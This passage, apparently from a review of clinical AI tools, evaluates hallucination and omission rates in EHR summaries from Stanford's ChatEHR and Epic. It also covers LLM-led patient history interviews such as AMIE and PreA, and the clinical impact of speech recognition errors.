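Whichever step fails, the physician treating the patient with a clot may see the same answer, "no serious bleeding on record." She can't tell from that answer whether the assistant searched ten years of notes from three hospitals or one year from her own hospital.

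### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford Medicine's first system, SecureGPT, launched in January 2024 as a web application in which staff could use LLMs with patient data, but they had to find the text in the record and paste it in. Its later system, ChatEHR, retrieves the data from the record. The clinician opens a tab in the patient's file, selects a date range and the kinds of data to include, such as notes, medication orders, laboratory results and outside records, and then enters a question. The software assembles the data, counts the tokens and chooses a suitable LLM. If the text exceeds that model's context window, the software splits it and processes the parts in parallel.

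Letting clinicians choose the dates makes answers faster and more focused, but a clinician who picks the last two years won't find a bleed from 2019. ChatEHR's standing instructions partly address this by requiring the LLM to answer only from the notes provided, and to explain when the information is missing or may lie outside the chosen dates. This warning helps only if the clinician reads it. Stanford picked these instructions from three versions after a physician scored 150 answers to questions about ten patient records, a small sample for a tool that covers every specialty.

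The platform also runs automations, which combine fixed instructions with fixed data to do one task repeatedly. Stanford piloted two in 2024. One summarised the histories of new patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, and about two-thirds of its summaries were usable. The other drafted summaries of a nurse's shift, and one in eight was usable. Shah and colleagues concluded that clinical experts had to refine the instructions and that each task needed its own selection of data.

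Seven automations are now in routine use. One looks for inpatients who could move to a site for less severe illness, which saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day. Another screens for infections after surgery. It deliberately flags many patients without infections, with a target of one true infection in every ten flags, because a trained reviewer examines each case and missing an infection is worse than reviewing a case unnecessarily.

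A fixed task is much easier to test than open chat. Stanford tests each automation on a set of patients with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and repeats the test whenever it changes the underlying LLM. In the chat window, clinicians can ask anything. Shah and colleagues sorted the clinicians' questions into 849 kinds of task, too many for any test prepared in advance to cover, so Stanford studies the logs afterwards. Summaries of the patient's history were the most common task, and about three-quarters of sessions had a single question and answer.

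Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on 9 September 2025. Each first had to watch a training video that covered how to phrase questions and stressed checking the answers before using them for decisions. Of 114 people who gave feedback on the video, 99 felt it had prepared them. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training and about 100 used the chat each day. These early users were probably keener and more comfortable with the technology than the average clinician, so their experience may not be typical.

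Most answers arrived in under 20 seconds, but those for large records took up to 50 seconds. Assembling the record took about two-thirds of the time in these slower cases, and more than 95% for the most complex patients, so a faster LLM would help little. The delay is longest for patients with long histories, whose records are the hardest to search by hand.

Stanford monitors whether the system runs properly, how good its answers are and how clinicians use them. Only about 5% of users rate answers, and two-thirds of the ratings are positive. The positive share was 72.6% for summaries of the clinical history and 95.6% for questions about what was delaying a patient's discharge. Ratings don't capture the most worrying errors, because clinicians can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

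Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat could save about $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, at an LLM cost of $0.16 per question. They assumed that each question saves ten minutes of searching but did not measure this. The time clinicians spend checking answers would reduce the saving.

### Checking a summary statement by statement

To measure errors in ChatEHR's summaries, Stanford adapted the method of *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a program that compares a text about a patient with the patient's record. An LLM splits the text into simple statements, so "She was admitted with pneumonia and received antibiotics" becomes one statement about the pneumonia and another about the antibiotics. The program splits the record into facts in the same way and stores them with their dates and authors. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, and an LLM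 labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

Chung and colleagues used a program to check an LLM's summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The program split the summary into 30 statements and labelled 27 as supported. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for his breathing tube, but the nurses' notes showed that staff had placed it for a procedure. The summary also mentioned vomiting, which did not appear in the facts retrieved from his record. A physician reading the summary would have had little reason to doubt either detail, because both are common in patients this ill.

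To test the program, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. This took them 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, one clinician would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 statements, so hospitals want to automate the checking.

VeriFact agreed with the final human labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that the program checks facts better than an average clinician. The comparison slightly favours the program, because the final labels came from majority votes and adjudication, which remove individual slips. A single clinician measured against those labels would probably also score above 88.5%. Clinicians disagreed most about possible errors. Agreement was only 34% on statements in LLM-written summaries that at least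 one clinician had labelled as not supported. Some of that drop is inevitable, because this group excludes every statement that all three clinicians considered supported. Even so, a precise count of errors depends partly on which clinicians label the statements.

Like any check against the record, VeriFact can't catch a mistake in the record itself, such as a wrong methotrexate dose in a signed note.

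### 16,500 unsupported claims in twelve weeks

Stanford's version checks short passages of the summary instead of single statements. For each passage, it retrieves up to 200 similar passages from the record and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether they support every relevant fact. Shah and colleagues ran this check on summaries from the pilot in July 2025, and again on a 10% sample of conversations after the launch.

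| Per summary | Pilot (447 summaries) | After launch (719 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one | 44% | 50% |

After the launch, half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged roughly four. Clinicians would benefit from knowing which half a summary belongs to, and Stanford plans to flag highly uncertain answers.

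The researchers reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most were of a few types. Some summaries put events in the wrong order or confused numbers such as laboratory values. Others attributed an action to the wrong person or misread the overall plan, for instance by presenting tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. The order of events can matter a great deal, since a rash suggests a penicillin allergy only if it appeared after the patient started the drug. Mistakes in the order are hard to catch with a quick search because the rash and the penicillin are both in the record.

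Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, ChatEHR produced 23,633 answers. About 30% of the sampled answers were summaries, which suggests about 7,100 summaries overall. At an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, they would have contained roughly 16,500 such claims, or almost 200 a day.

That figure does not count patients harmed, or even mistakes that could have harmed someone. The judge may be wrong, especially if the search missed the passage that supports a claim. It is also told to mark a fact as unsupported if a reader could only infer it with outside knowledge, so it might record an error when a summary calls a patient diabetic because she takes insulin. Many of the real errors will be trivial or caught in time.

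In an older study, errors were common but their potential for harm was low on average. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. The errors' average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7. Across GPT-4 and a second, weaker model, only three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse.

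To estimate harm from the 16,500 claims, Stanford would need to know what fraction could change a patient's care and how often clinicians miss the ones that could. If, hypothetically, one claim in 100 could change care and clinicians caught nine out of ten of those, about 16 would get through in twelve weeks. Shah and colleagues report neither fraction. They had the judge rate each summary's potential for harm, from none to death, but don't report the ratings. The 16,500 also leaves out omissions from the summaries and all mistakes in the 70% of answers that weren't summaries, so it isn't an upper limit on errors.

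### Epic's summaries in seven hospitals

Far more hospitals use Epic's summaries than ChatEHR. Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic's tool for inpatients in a seven-hospital system, using 706 summaries from 445 encounters. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

Yesil Science describes the other notes as ignored, but the article doesn't establish whether the software left them out by design or failed to find them. Some signs point to design. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, probably the same tool, as an analysis of recent patient data. In Epic's *Nurses Save Time and Keep Families Connected Using AI*, a chief nursing information officer recommends it for catching up on the last 36 hours. A tool with that purpose should skip most of a long record,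 just as a nurse would at the start of a shift. But HMH Maestro lists several kinds of inpatient summary, including a "Patient Story" for clinicians who are new to the patient, which could easily need a note from 2019. Using a low share of notes is therefore reasonable for a summary of recent events but potentially dangerous for a Patient Story, and an average over all summaries can't separate the two. Even if leaving out older notes is sensible, clinicians need to know that the tool does it, or they may mistake a summary of recent events for a summary of the whole history.

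The researchers also built a program that splits summaries into small statements and flags hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary.

The program was validated on only five summaries, where it disagreed with the physicians on about nine of the 295 statements. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9%. If all nine were errors the program had missed, it would be nearer 15%. Either rate is substantial, but this doesn't show that Epic's tool is three times as bad as ChatEHR, with its 2.33 claims per summary, because Epic's summaries contained about 60 statements each, the two programs divided text differently, and the patients and the purposes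 of the summaries differed.

When the software generated a summary again, the new version often differed from the old one. Among 385 such pairs, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate if they include different true facts, and new notes may have justified some of the changes. But if the choice of facts varies by chance, two physicians who open the same patient's summary an hour apart may learn different things, and neither will know what the other version contained. In that case, a hospital that tests only one summary per patient will also underestimate what can go wrong.

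In the accompanying survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure seems high for a tool with this many flagged statements, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

### Why omissions are harder to find

VeriFact and the two programs that evaluated ChatEHR's and Epic's summaries check only the statements a summary contains, so they don't detect omissions. A summary that leaves out a lung nodule a radiologist wanted to scan again can still score 100% if every statement in it has support.

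Reversing the method, by splitting the record into facts and looking for each one in the summary, doesn't solve the problem because a good summary leaves out nearly all of them. A program would have to pick out the nodule from thousands of normal results and old complaints, and the choice depends on the reader. An anaesthetist needs to know that inserting a breathing tube was difficult in 2015, but a dermatologist probably doesn't. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) therefore distinguishes checking whether claims have a source, which requires only the record, from measuring completeness, which requires a reference summary containing what the new one should include.

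In San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from the early Epic tool. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false information five times. Some information was missing because the tool's small context window often couldn't fit all the relevant notes, but physicians also found omissions from notes that the tool had processed. The true number of omissions was probably higher, because a physician who hadn't read the whole chart could easily miss one.

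*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rating scale for LLM summaries that researchers in Wisconsin designed to cover omissions and relevance as well as false statements. According to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), in November 2026 the university and its health system announced an automatic judge based on the scale, and any hospital can get the judge free through Epic's open-source repository. An automatic judge can read far more of the chart than a busy physician, but it still has to find the nodule and identify it as important, which is the task the summarising LLM failed. A hospital should therefore test the judge on summaries with known gaps before trusting a high score.

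For a fixed task, a simpler option is to have specialists list in advance what every summary must cover, such as allergies, blood thinners, serious past bleeding, pending results and follow-up that a radiologist has requested. A program can then search the record for each item and compare what it finds with the summary. This suits automations like Stanford's pre-visit summaries, which serve the same purpose for every patient. In open chat, the necessary facts change with every question, so a fixed list will miss some.

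## Taking the history from the patient

An assistant that searches the record can only find what somebody wrote there. If a patient has had chest pain for a week and told nobody, someone has to ask about it. An assistant that interviews patients must therefore decide what to ask next, which a record search doesn't require.

### What a clinical interview must do

Suppose a 58-year-old man has booked a visit for heartburn, and an assistant interviews him by text the evening before. It asks where the pain is, and he types, "Behind my breastbone. It burns." It asks when he gets it, and he answers, "Mostly after dinner." It asks whether antacids help, and he writes, "Sometimes, I think." The assistant then drafts a summary that suggests acid reflux, and his physician plans to prescribe a drug that reduces stomach acid.

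The assistant didn't ask whether the pain comes on with effort. If it had, the man would have said that the pain comes on when he walks his dog up a hill after dinner and stops when he stands still, and that since Monday he has had it on flat ground too. That pattern suggests unstable angina, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle and a heart attack may follow. He should go to an emergency department that night for a heart tracing and blood tests. But what he did tell the assistant was true, so a reviewer who compared the summary with the transcript would find no false statement.

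The question about effort was more useful than the one about antacids because its answer could change the plan. "After dinner" also needed a follow-up, since the walk caused the symptoms, not the meal. Reflux may still have been the likelier explanation at the start, but an interviewer has to ask about the heart anyway because missing a heart problem could kill the patient. The interview stopped too early, but if an interview goes on too long, a tired patient may answer carelessly or close the chat window.

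Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, turned these demands into a training method. At each turn, the LLM knows only the patient's opening complaint and the answers so far. It either asks another question or stops and lists five possible diagnoses. The researchers scored each practice interview with this formula:

Reward = recall + (recall ÷ best recall) × (1 − rank ÷ 5) − α × turns ÷ 2

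Recall is the share of findings in the clinician's original note that the interview brought out, and best recall is the highest share that any practice interview achieved. Rank is the position of the correct diagnosis in the list, and α sets the penalty for each extra turn. An interview scores zero if the correct diagnosis is not on the list. If two interviews both rank the correct diagnosis first and the best recall is 0.8, then before the length penalty, one that brought out 80% of the findings scores 1.6, while one that reached a correct guess after bringing out 20% scores 0.4.

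After training with this method, a small LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 21 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. The test covered ten conditions and used simulated patients. The formula also gives every finding equal weight, so pain on effort counts no more than a minor detail, and it gives no credit for a question that the original clinician forgot to ask.

### Questioning in simulated interviews

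Microsoft's MAI-DxO gathered information well from a gatekeeper program that held a complete written case. LLMs have done less well with simulated patients who answer more like real people. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and LLMs interviewed the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns each. The residents diagnosed an average of 29 cases correctly, compared with 16 for the LLMs. The residents asked specific questions, such as whether the patient became breathless when lying flat, which can indicate heart failure. The LLMs tended to ask general screening questions.

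*Hx2Dx* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong diagnosis after an interview: the LLM never obtained the decisive finding, or it obtained the finding and misread it. There is good evidence for the first. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, an otherwise strong model, reached wrong diagnoses because it asked too few questions and missed information. LLMs with extra medical training were not better at questioning. Prompting LLMs to ask follow-up questions may not help either. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that doing so made their diagnoses worse in MediQ, an earlier benchmark.

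An LLM can reach the correct diagnosis after a poor interview. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found cases in which an LLM named the right disease without obtaining enough evidence for it. A hospital that scores only the final diagnosis would count these cases as successes, although the same approach could lead to a wrong diagnosis for another patient.

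Collecting many facts does not prove that an assistant has taken a history well. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, by then an old model, with six clinicians at interviewing simulated psychiatric patients. GPT-4o recovered 88.0% of the key facts and the clinicians 38.9%. But when a topic had never come up, GPT-4o still gave a definite answer about it 56.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the clinicians. It explored the safety concerns it identified, such as a risk of self-harm, 33.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the clinicians.

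The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage. They had about 20 minutes to type an interview that routinely takes over an hour at their institution, and they filled in the form from memory, whereas GPT-4o had the transcript. The unsupported answers are still a serious problem for hospitals. A summary that reads "no pain on exertion" when nobody asked is more dangerous than one that leaves exertion out, because the physician will probably not ask about it. Summaries should mark "patient said no" and "not asked" differently.

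### What real people leave out

Unlike simulated patients, who know every detail of their case and keep answering, real people decide what to mention, often without knowing what matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured how much this reduces an LLM's usefulness. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

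When the LLMs received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which mostly used search engines and trusted websites, did better than the LLM users at naming conditions and about the same at choosing care.

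Part of the loss occurred before the LLM gave any advice. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In a sample of 30, 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them added symptoms later. The rest of the loss occurred when people had to choose among the LLM's suggestions. A hospital interview avoids some of that difficulty because a clinician reads the result, but it does not reduce the risk that patients give incomplete information.

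Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the real participants' success. So although simulated interviews can reveal weak questioning, a hospital can't predict from a good score how its patients will fare.

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Newer models may ask better questions, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with people and current models. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* is the closest newer evidence, but it tests advice rather than questioning. It used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians to examine the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool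 recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases. Some of these cases described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the tool advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) leads the interview instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer the right facts. It keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses them to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it tells the patient what it has understood and asks for corrections.

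In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. At the end of the chat, AMIE presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies.

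A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and was to stop it if anyone was at risk of harm, the patient became very distressed by it or asked to end it, or AMIE's output might cause clinical harm. No physician had to stop a conversation. Physicians added something three times, once to check symptoms for a possible emergency, which the patient didn't have, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was in the future.

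This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. Even with no stops in 100, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Clinic staff had also screened out patients who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognise the man with angina and send him to hospital.

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their visit. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the charts to establish each final diagnosis. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 and at the top of the list in 55 (56%). The patients' clinicians could see these suggestions before the visit, and 52 of the final diagnoses rested on judgement without a confirming test. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses the researchers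 used to score it. But accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, so this influence probably doesn't explain most of the result.

Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' clinicians, without knowing whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE couldn't examine patients or see their records, while the clinicians could do both and also had AMIE's transcripts. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam of Google describe the gap as expected for these reasons. Without the record, for example, AMIE may well suggest repeating a scan that was normal last month.

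Access to the record may not solve the whole problem, because chatbots can recommend unneeded care even in simple cases. In a study reported by UNSW (2025), researchers posed as patients with unstable angina or asthma in 384 trials of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot. It diagnosed 77.3% of cases correctly, more than Chinese primary care providers did, but recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate drugs in 57.8%.

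Every patient in the Boston study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it improved the visits. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to read AMIE's output beforehand. They found it helpful in 75% of the other 44. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful.

In the study, AMIE's confidence also rose as conversations went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right. A rule that ends the interview once the LLM is confident enough would therefore end some interviews with the wrong diagnosis. A safer rule would require the assistant to ask at least a short list of set questions about every chest pain.

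### PreA in two Chinese hospitals

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA in a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. Many patients in that health system go straight to a specialist without a referral. PreA interviews the patient on a phone by voice or text, then writes a report for the specialist with the history, one to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests.

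The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed the results for 2,069. The patients saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. Interviews lasted about three and a half minutes and nine exchanges.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 34.8%). Specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 in the control group. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it. Help from staff made no significant difference to any of these results.

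Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have looked better. Patients also knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could easily tell. The shorter consultation is therefore the most reliable result. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's report than the control report, which reduces the time they saved from 76 seconds to about 65. Patients spent more time overall because their interview took longer than the consultation time it saved.

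A shorter consultation isn't necessarily a better one. As Basu notes, the trial didn't measure repeat visits, adverse events, or diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard. If PreA had failed to ask the man with angina about exertion, and the specialist had accepted a diagnosis of reflux and finished a minute early, his visit would have improved the trial's main result.

It is unclear whether specialists relied on PreA's suggestions. A computer classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes on PreA patients from those on control patients, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that the specialists kept reasoning for themselves. But 72 of the 111 specialists called PreA useful for decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions as valuable, so the suggestions probably had some effect. Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*,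 have registered a randomised trial in China that should help answer the question. It will compare standard intake, AI intake alone, and AI intake with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and look for distortions in physicians' decisions.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues also trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded primary care consultations. With simulated patients, this version took worse histories and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. The recordings came from hurried clinics, and the model had picked up their omissions. A hospital that wants to train an interviewer on its own conversations should first check that they are good examples of history-taking.

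### Preparing patients for a visit

An assistant can also help patients decide what to tell and ask their clinician, leaving the full history for the visit. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested this with 802 US adults in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. Their agent gathers some context, explains what is likely to happen, answers questions and builds a prioritised list of topics to raise. The control group used a chatbot on the same LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal instructions. The trial therefore measured the benefit of a structured conversation over an ordinary chatbot conversation, but not whether using a chatbot is better than using none.

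| Share of conversations | Structured agent | Control chatbot | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% | 16.6 |
| Clinicians rated every step safe | 93.7% | 96.4% | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% | 16.8 |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% | 14.3 |
| Patient was satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% | 12.0 |

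These are worthwhile gains from better instructions alone, but people abandoned 42% of the conversations, and the clinicians reviewed only the completed ones. Only 59 follow-up responses came from people who had since seen a clinician. Among them, 72% of the structured group and 69% of the control group had raised the topics they prepared, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that patients felt better prepared, but it doesn't show that their visits went better.

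Patients' ratings also had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Patients can't easily notice when an interviewer leaves out a question. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test with simulated psychiatric patients, the best LLMs scored higher than human experts for expressed empathy but lower for interview quality. A hospital that judges its interviewer by satisfaction surveys could miss the most important failures.

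### Who can use a text interview

The Boston study enrolled only patients who spoke English as their primary language and had an account on the clinic's online portal and a laptop or desktop computer. It excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. People over 60 made up more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complex histories. Patients with the most to report may therefore be especially likely to stop before they finish giving their history.

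None of these trials shows that a text interview works for someone who is acutely ill. A patient fighting for breath can't type for ten minutes. A patient with delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in hospital, may give fluent answers that are wrong. A nurse at the bedside would see blue lips or wandering attention, but a text interview captures only the patient's words. An assistant should begin with a few questions about emergencies and refer patients to a member of staff if they answer yes to any of them or if their answers don't make sense.

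A relative can sometimes answer for the patient, and care partners made up 22% of the participants in the PreA trial. This helps many patients, but relatives can also mislead an assistant. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were about 12 times as high when the case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The assistant should record who gave each answer and, where possible, put the most important questions to the patient.

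PreA provides the best evidence on people with little schooling. It included voice input and simpler wording, and 15% of participants had no more than a primary education. Consultations became shorter at every level of education, which suggests that patients with little schooling could use it, but doesn't show that their histories were as complete as other patients'. In *MedRoundsQA*, simulated patients with low literacy easily sidetracked the LLMs. Voice input removes the need to type, but it adds speech recognition errors.

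There is even less evidence across languages. The two Google trials enrolled only English speakers, and PreA worked in Chinese. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a general-purpose LLM on symptom descriptions in Japanese and found that it repeatedly recommended too little urgency for dangerous symptoms. The test had only 24 urgent cases, all simulated, so it can't show how much the language contributed. Translation is also difficult because everyday words for symptoms rarely match exactly across languages. A patient who reports being "dizzy" may mean that the room spins, that she nearly faints or that she is unsteady on her feet, and each points to different causes. If the assistant translates the word without asking which she means, the physician will read a clear symptom that the patient may not have.

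## Speech recognition in the clinic

Voice interviews and ambient scribes depend on a speech recogniser. The LLM usually works from the transcript alone, so it can't check an odd sentence against the recording.

### From sound to transcript

A microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and the device measures that signal thousands of times a second. The recogniser uses these measurements to calculate which words the speaker most probably said, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. It also uses language patterns it learned in training. "Ileum", part of the bowel, and "ilium", part of the hip bone, sound the same, so only the surrounding words show which one a surgeon meant. But when the sound is unclear, these patterns can also lead the recogniser to replace an unusual phrase with a common one.

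The software must also work out who is speaking, a step called diarisation. It separates speech from silence and noise, groups the speech by voice, and gives each voice a role such as patient or clinician. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) found error rates of 21% and 23% for two widely used programs on real recordings of clinicians and patients. The errors were missed speech, noise mistaken for speech, and speech assigned to the wrong person. If a daughter mentions her own penicillin allergy during her father's visit, assigning her words to him could put the allergy in his record, even if every word is transcribed correctly.

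### Word error rate

To calculate word error rate, researchers compare the recogniser's transcript with one that a person has checked:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a patient says, "I don't get pain in my chest when I walk up the hill to the shops early in the morning." If the recogniser drops "don't" and gets the other 19 words right, the word error rate is only 5%, but the patient now appears to have a classic symptom of heart disease. A transcript that kept "don't" but had "a hill" for "the hill" and "shop" for "shops" would have an error rate of 10% without changing the clinical meaning.

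The rate also depends heavily on the recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports a rate of 3.5% for Whisper, a free recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, on recordings of people reading aloud. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports 45.2% for a Whisper-based program on routine primary care visits. The researchers think this figure overstates the errors, partly because the human transcripts contained placeholders in place of personal details, but they also mention poor audio. Recognisers do especially badly on short replies. A 2026 review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, cites older work in which they failed on more than 94% of brief yes-or-no cues, which patients often use when answering questions about symptoms.

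### The same consultations with added noise

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how noise affects safety. The study added different noises, at three levels, to 272 simulated English-language consultations, about 52 hours of audio. Whisper transcribed every version. The same LLM, with the same instructions and settings, then turned each transcript into a structured record that included a level of urgency. Differences between the records for two versions of a consultation should therefore come from the noise.

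Another LLM, GPT-5.2, scored each output from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning the output contained at least one serious error, such as a wrong number or a missing warning sign.

Without added noise, the word error rate was 16.54% and 13.60% of the outputs were unsafe. The quietest steady noise, from places such as offices and traffic, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 points, to 17.25%. The share of unsafe outputs doubled to 27.21%, or from 37 consultations to 74. Background speech did far more damage:

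| Unsafe outputs | Quietest noise (15 dB) | Middle (10 dB) | Loudest (5 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady background noise | 27.2% | 25.7% | 40.4% |
| Background speech | 66.9% | 78.7% | 91.5% |

At 15 dB the consultation audio has about 32 times the power of the noise, and at 5 dB about three times. The small dip for steady noise amounts to four consultations and probably depends on which sentences the noise happened to cover.

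Jiang and colleagues give examples of small changes with large effects. A patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless became one who could climb three or four steps. Two hours of pain became two days, which could make an emergency look less urgent. The loudest steady noise raised the share of consultations with a negation error, such as "no fever" becoming "fever", from 19% to 40%. Background speech can also add false details. In one example, a patient with a sore ankle seemed to say that he took metformin, a diabetes drug.

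Under steady noise, the level of urgency stayed the same in more than 91% of consultations. A hospital that checked only whether patients went to the right place would have missed most of these errors.

No clinician scored the outputs, and GPT-5.2 had also drafted the list of facts before physicians corrected it, so the absolute rates could be too high or too low. The comparison between noise levels is more reliable because the same judge scored every version. Commercial scribes may also handle noise better than this combination of models. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated six products excellent at keeping non-conversational noise out of the note, although two were poor with several speakers. However, that test used only four standardised consultations, and a scribe could keep a noise out of the note but still get the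 words spoken over it wrong.

### Measuring the clinical effect

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians read 298 patient utterances that a speech recogniser had got wrong, taken from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and mock primary care consultations. For each one, the clinicians decided whether someone who saw only the transcript would misunderstand the patient's condition, and whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant. Word error rate tracked their judgements poorly. Measures that compare the meaning of two texts did somewhat better, but still tracked them poorly.

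The two clinicians gave the same label 79% of the time and then resolved their disagreements. Ellis and colleagues tuned a prompt for the LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce the agreed labels. On 50 new cases, the LLM matched 90% of the agreed labels, while one clinician's first answers had matched 94% and the other's 80%. With so few cases, the LLM's true accuracy could plausibly be from 82% to 96%.

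This method needs a correct human transcript for comparison. It also covers only patients' speech and judges each utterance with a few preceding turns, so it can't show whether an error would reach the note. Kuhn cites a test of five scribes in which only 19.5% of transcript errors reached the note.

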